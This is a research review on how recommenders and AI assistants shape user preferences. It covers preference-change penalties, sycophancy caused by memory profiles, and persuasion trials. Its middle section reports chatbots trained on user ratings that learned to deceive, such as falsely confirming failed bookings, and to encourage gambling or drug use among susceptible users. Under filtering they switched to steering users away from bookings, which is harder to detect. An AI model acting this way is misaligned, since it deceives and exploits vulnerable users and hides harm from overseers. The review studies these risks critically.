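### Why the safeguard needs a model of people

To apply this penalty, a designer has to estimate how a user's preferences would have developed under a different recommender, which requires a model of how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues consider measuring only changes in behaviour, but the system would then no longer represent what people want separately from what they do. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues argue that systems will influence people's preferences whether or not designers model the process, so ignoring it offers no protection. They compare ignoring this influence to removing sensitive traits such as race from a system's data, which doesn't reliably prevent discrimination.

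This is a strong argument for explicit models of people, but a model that can predict unwanted influence can also help produce it. The 2022 experiments show both uses. The researchers trained one recommender with the penalty and one without it, using the same learned model of users as the practice environment. When they tested both on the original simulated users, the value under initial preferences was 5.61 with the penalty and −1.24 without it. Since both recommenders were trained with the same model of users, the difference came from the objective.

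The learned model also overestimated the sum of the three values for the harmful recommender, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, its estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The model therefore ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a company that used it to decide whether a recommender was safe enough to release would have underestimated the harm.

The estimates would be even harder to make for real users, because people's choices can't confirm the rule assumed to connect those choices to preferences. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users with language models instead of hand-written rules. Each simulated user has a base profile drawn from a real person's history and a second profile that changes as recommendations arrive. This allows richer behaviour, but the changes depend on a language model's predictions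 of how people develop.

Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that anyone can yet separate natural changes in preferences from those a recommender causes. They suggest restricting long-horizon learning to the parts of a system that represent interests other than the user's, such as those of content creators. The part that represents the user would then not be rewarded for the long-term effects of changing them.

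### Language models that learn whom to exploit

Training chatbots on users' ratings could create the same incentive. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

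Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that their booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.

In simulated therapy conversations, some users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged habits such as gambling or drug use, while others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits and treat everyone else properly. In this test, it received a written profile of each user, which contained hints that the susceptible ones were gullible or overdependent on the therapist.

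Williams and colleagues then checked whether the chatbot needed those hints. In these follow-up tests, half the users were susceptible:

- When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned that users who liked red were susceptible and users who liked blue were not. It learned this faster than it had with the hints about gullibility.
- When there was no profile and the opening messages gave only faint clues, the chatbot struggled to tell users apart from a single message but managed it in conversations of two turns.
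- When there was no profile and the opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to rely on how users responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

A chatbot can therefore learn to target people without a stored profile, although the errors in the last test suggest that a profile makes the targeting more precise. Precision matters most when susceptible users are rare. Suppose a harmful reply gains 1 point with a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. It then raises the chatbot's expected score only if the user is more than 50% likely to be susceptible. If half of all users are susceptible, even a weak clue that a user is one of them is enough. If 2% are, the clue must be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. The tests without profiles don't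 show whether a chatbot could identify such a small minority from conversation alone.

Conventional safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from falsely confirming bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

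These experiments used simulated users and small models from 2024, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They show what a model can learn from the incentive, but not how often current assistants behave this way. Williams and colleagues also call the behaviour "feedback gaming", because the chatbot exploited weaknesses in how users gave ratings and didn't need to change the users' values.

### Experiments with real people

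A field experiment on X gives better evidence that a ranking system can change people. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The 4,965 participants (according to Nature Asia's summary) included people who had previously used each type of feed.

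*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* found that switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and moved their opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The paper detected no effect on which party they supported.

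An earlier experiment with Meta, during the 2020 US election, found that turning off Facebook's algorithm made no measurable difference to political attitudes. Gauthier and his co-authors conclude that initial exposure to X's algorithm has lasting effects on people's attitudes and on the accounts they follow. This may help explain the earlier result, because if the same is true of Facebook, turning the algorithm off would come too late to reveal its influence.

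The X experiment shows that the feed changed people, but it doesn't show that the change increased engagement. The conservative shift might have made users easier to engage, or it might have been a side effect of the posts the algorithm selected. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find out whether the users whose opinions moved most also became more active as a result.

An exploratory analysis in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) suggests that a different objective would at least change what people see. Researchers asked users of Twitter (now X) to say whether they wanted to see each of about twenty tweets, then compared the ten each user wanted most with the ten that ranked highest for engagement. They found that the preferred tweets were less angry, sad and anxious, less partisan, and less hostile to opposing groups.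 They did not test whether seeing the preferred tweets instead would have changed anyone.

Conversation can also shift people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a chatbot made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on which way it argued, and the change persisted. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that people's value priorities shifted temporarily towards personal focus after they interacted with language models. The chatbot in the moral values study was designed to persuade, so the study shows that a chatbot can influence people's values, but not that training one on people's responses would lead it to do so.

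### Whose preferences should count

Suppose someone asks an assistant to help them eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, they tell it to forget that and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment methods usually treat preferences as fixed and so don't resolve this conflict. They give each person a separate reward function for each state of mind and allow the system's actions to change which one applies. They compare eight rules for deciding which of the person's evaluations should count.

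| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves the person satisfied |
| The person at the start | Can lock in preferences the person would later reject |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping the person develop any further |
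| The person at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | May leave the system little it can do |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still allows influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to decide what is correct |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often allows only doing nothing |

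One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories but would if a system showed him some. He currently values seeing them at −100, but would value seeing them at +100 if he became a believer. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. If the system scores each step by Bob's values at that step, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. If it scores every step by his values at the start, it leaves him alone. But if it meets Bob after he has become a believer, it keeps him one under that same rule.

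The rule based on initial preferences does not always discourage influence either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

The numbers alone can't show which influence is acceptable. Bob's figures could also describe a student who dislikes a subject until a good teacher makes it interesting, and most people would approve of the teacher. Carroll and his co-authors conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or make difficult moral judgements about influence. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences.

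Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply in *Constructive Alignment* that the aim should be to govern how preferences change, since any system that people use will influence them. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, a person's sense of identity and broader values, which can conflict. They consider a change good if the person endorses it on reflection, it rests on sound information and it doesn't result from manipulation. The late-night viewer might want the service to deepen her interest in history without making her fonder of clips. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no direct way to state such a wish.

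*Who's in Charge?* applies a similar standard to conversations with AI assistants. It counts a change of view as genuine moral learning if the user has thought about the assistant's perspective and feels that the new view represents their own values. It doesn't count a user's values as distorted just because they regret how an action turned out.

Both proposals face the difficulty that sufficiently thorough influence would also change what people endorse. An assistant might soothe a person's health worries until they were truly content with fast food and approved of the change. Kanwal and Tran themselves cite evidence that the way researchers ask about preferences affects the answers. A system rewarded for people's approval of how they had changed would have an incentive to influence that approval too.

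A service could instead ask the viewer at the start which changes in herself she would welcome, and store her answer where the recommender can't affect it. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing her mind about which changes are welcome, but the service would also hold her to her first answer even after she had changed.

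## Whether knowing the user makes assistants flatter and persuade

Many assistants now keep a memory profile, a short summary of the user that the system writes from earlier conversations and shows to the language model before it answers. The late-night viewer's profile might record that she loves history, wants to watch more lectures and hates being told off. If she asks at 11.30 pm whether another hour of clips would do any harm, the assistant could use the profile to remind her that she wanted to watch more lectures, or to find the excuse she would most like to hear.

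Williams and colleagues found that chatbots trained to win approval can learn which users to exploit. In most of the experiments below, researchers changed only the information the model had about the user, not its training.

### Agreeing with people and mirroring their views

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 students at US colleges to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then compared how several models answered new questions with these conversations as context and with no context.

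Agreement sycophancy means affirming or flattering the user too readily. Perspective sycophancy means presenting information from the user's point of view, even without endorsing that view.

The test for agreement used ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten, so an answer that didn't suggest the poster was at fault counted as sycophantic. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority view of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

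| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

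The profiles summarised the same conversations, so they gave the models no new facts about the students. Yet for three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information.

Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern. The researchers think it may be poor at building profiles. It also produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude, so its result is less reliable than the others. Unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised its rate by 15 points, so some of its increase had nothing to do with the user. GPT 5.1's result shows that a profile doesn't have to make a model more agreeable, although even without a profile, GPT 5.1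 found no fault with the poster in 41% of its answers.

To test for mirroring, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own politics. Giving the models the students' conversations made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately from the conversations, the rating was about 0.4 higher for Claude and 0.24 higher for GPT than when the model could infer nothing.

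By contrast, how well a model understood a student's personality had no significant effect on how often it agreed. Unlike mirroring a person's politics, telling her she did nothing wrong doesn't require an assistant to know anything about her.

### The right profile and the wrong one

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether the profile has to be accurate. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people. Each message was designed to get the model to agree with a claim. The researchers counted agreement as a fault only when the model should have corrected or doubted the claim.

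Researchers tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while a different person's profile changed it very little. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

The effect therefore depends on which profile the model is given. However, the two profiles differed in relevance as well as accuracy, because the researchers had written each message with a particular person in mind. Suppose a keen cook claims that rice is safe to eat after a night on the worktop. A cyclist's profile would be wrong for this user and also irrelevant to rice. A better control would be the profile of another cook who worries about food poisoning. If that profile made the model less likely to agree, the model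 would be responding to the opinions it attributes to the user.

Inappropriate agreement also rose by 1.7 to 2.6 points when the researchers replaced the profile with about 32,000 tokens (word pieces) of chat rich in personal detail, even if the chat belonged to somebody else. The same amount of science and coding questions lowered it by 1.5 points. Putting those questions between the right profile and the message cut the combined increase to 2.4 points. An assistant might therefore flatter less if it consulted the profile only when a task required it.

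### Memories that crowd out the question

Flattery is one of several ways an assistant can overuse what it knows about the user. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, call the general problem over-personalisation. Their benchmark has 1,700 questions that test for three faults: bringing personal details into unrelated answers, giving similar answers to different questions, and sycophancy. They tested six models with four memory systems, and every combination scored between 26.2% and 61.1% worse than the same model without memory.

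Part of this gap is built into the test. A model without memory has no personal details to bring in, so it scores almost 100 out of 100 for relevance. The sycophancy questions are a fairer comparison. Some of them contained a factual mistake related to the user's interests. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these mistakes fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

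Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems retrieved entries even when they were irrelevant to the question. The models gave these memories more than twice as much weight as the question, after adjusting for length. Systems that built a summary or profile of the user tended to do worse than one that only looked up passages from old conversations. This fits Jain's finding that profiles had more effect than the conversations they were based on.

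The researchers also tried filtering and compressing the memories, which helped a little but often made the assistant worse at using personal information when it should.

### Why two large experiments on persuasion seem to disagree

A profile might also help an assistant change people's minds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate political and social issues in short written exchanges. Each person argued an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, and GPT-4 had instructions to "astutely use this information".

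The odds that people moved towards their opponent's view were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal information than when it was a human without any. Put another way, in pairs where one opponent was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 won

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

of the time.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found a far smaller effect. Their three experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved their ratings by 8.34 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The team tried putting the person's opinion and reasons in the prompt, training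 the model on personalised conversations, and using a reward model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

The two figures differ mainly because they come from different comparisons. The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 that has personal information with a human who doesn't, so it combines the effect of the information with any advantage GPT-4 has over people. The 0.43-point figure compares models with and without the information.

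Salvi's experiment also compared GPT-4 with and without personal information. The original article reported that the information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but this result came from a calculation error, which the team fixed in an *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected increase in the odds is 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. By the formula above, GPT-4 with the information would win against GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 69%. Only 150 people debated each version, too few to tell a large effect from a negligible one. Hackenburg's much larger sample gives a better estimate of what personalisation adds in political conversations.

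The settings may also have mattered. Salvi's team limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Hackenburg's models could use many facts, and those that made more factual claims tended to persuade better. A model that is already persuasive may gain less from knowing its audience. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) suggests this may explain why matching arguments to people's party made no consistent difference in an earlier experiment.

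### Arguments that fit a person's values

Newer trials suggest that the effect depends on how the assistant uses the information. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The stocks were similar enough that any order was defensible. The AI defended an assigned ranking, regardless of what the person had chosen. It always had the same evidence, but for some people it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, and for some it matched its tone to their personality.

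Matching the tone made no reliable difference to people's decisions. Tailoring the arguments raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

The AI's ranking here had no connection with what would suit the person, unlike the advice of a good financial adviser, who also relates advice to the client's values and might reasonably change their mind. The AI could have used the same profile to move the person towards any of the six possible orders. This is therefore the clearest evidence that an account of someone's values can help steer them to an arbitrary choice.

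People who received tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced, but they rated the AI no differently on any of seven measures, including trust, correctness and willingness to use it again. A company that relied on such ratings wouldn't notice if its assistant began to steer people.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that tailoring can also make an assistant less persuasive. Their 407 participants read about flood barriers in a fictional city and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts. In some conversations it used analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies, and in some it took a warm tone, with praise and emojis. It was most persuasive when it did neither. Analogies and warmth each reduced its persuasiveness, but combining them removed most of the loss. In every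 condition, most of the people who had approved the budget changed their minds.

An analogy from gardening gives someone no new reason to reject a flood budget, whereas an argument about risk may matter to a cautious investor. That would explain why the two trials had different results, but they also used different tasks and measures of persuasion. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a similar problem in earlier work. Studies that used psychological traits had found more benefit from personalisation than those that used demographic data, but the two groups of studies differed in too many other ways to show that the type of data was responsible.

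Accurate personalisation matters for persuasion too, though the effects are small. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, gave people a 10-cent bonus and showed them appeals from six charities. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some to a very different reader, and some were generic. In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly personalised appeals raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly personalised appeals raised less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly personalised appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for wrongly personalised ones.

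Yazan and colleagues also describe four political experiments by Lin and co-authors that show how easily researchers can overrate personalisation. In the first three, chatbots tailored their answers to people's stated preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth included a group whose chatbot didn't personalise its answers, and there was no significant difference between the groups.

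### Five days of advice

All of these trials measured the effect of a brief encounter. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about the user.

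People felt closer to the chatbot over the days, whether or not it was personalised. In a final task about new uses for a household object, neither personalised group accepted more of the AI's impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation. However, the group whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, and the number of personal details they revealed grew faster. Both differences come from exploratory analyses, so they need confirmation.

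After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the group with the unpersonalised chatbot. But the chatbot with memory had no stored information to use that day, so it differed from the unpersonalised one only in being instructed to personalise. As in Jain's experiment, the instruction itself may have had an effect, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the information.

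### What an assistant can do with knowledge of its user

Defenders of explicit user models reply that an assistant needs to know people to help them resist their own errors. Wahlster's tutoring program could correct its student because it kept a record of what the student believed. An assistant without such a record can correct only the mistakes that appear in the current message.

In the best-known study, described by Caffier and colleagues, Costello and co-authors (2024) had a language model hold personalised conversations with 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. This shows that an assistant can use information about a person's views to challenge those views, but not how much the personalisation contributed. Hackenburg's results suggest that facts may account for most of the effect.

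Some evidence also suggests that models respond to a wish to be challenged. In Bhattacharjee's tests without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. A profile saying that the late-night viewer wants the assistant to argue with her about clips might have a similar effect. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied openness in the messages, so someone would still have to test whether a stored request works as well. The same figures suggest that a profile saying she hates being told off could make the assistant more agreeable when she most needs correcting.

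Evidence about vulnerable people is thinner. None of these experiments tested whether a profile helps an assistant recognise that someone is in distress or becoming too dependent on it. The nearest result comes from the five-day trial, where people whose chatbot had no information about them, or remembered their conversations, ended the week less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. If so, the benefit came from how people saw the chatbot, not from its ability to notice when they were vulnerable.

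### Separating the profile from the training

The experiments on profiles and flattery used models already trained to act as assistants, usually with some form of human feedback. A profile might lead any model to flatter its user, or it might do so only when training has taught the model to seek approval. In the second case, the model just uses the profile to work out what the user would approve of.

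Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied training and profiles separately. For the training study, they picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to encourage flattery. A language model wrote a marking scheme for each value and another for its opposite. The scheme for supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that "validate their views". The team trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each scheme. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap grew steadily during training. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions.

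They didn't test whether a profile has more effect on the copies trained to be supportive. An experiment that did so could start from one model that has had no training on human feedback. Researchers would train one copy on users' approval and another on whether its answers are correct, then test both with and without a profile. Suppose inappropriate agreement rose from 30% to 40% in the copy trained for approval, and from 20% to 21% in the one trained for accuracy. The part of the profile's effect that depends on the training would be

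(40 − 30) − (21 − 20) = 9 points

and the remedy would be to change the training. If the profile added 10 points to both copies, holding the profile would be a risk under either kind of training, and developers would need to limit what the model sees.

The researchers would have to control several other things:

- Every version should get the same instructions, with and without the request to personalise, because that request may explain much of what Jain's team found.
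- The wrong profiles should describe people with the same interests and opposite opinions, so that they differ from the right ones in accuracy but not in relevance.
- Some copies should see profiles during training and others shouldn't. Williams's chatbots had profiles while they were learning whom to exploit, and a model that meets its first profile after training may behave differently.
- The test should include claims that are true. Otherwise, a model that disputes everything would get a perfect score.

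Researchers could also use the same copies to study persuasion. Each copy would defend a randomly assigned recommendation, as the AI did in the stock experiment, and the researchers would record people's decisions and their ratings of the advice.
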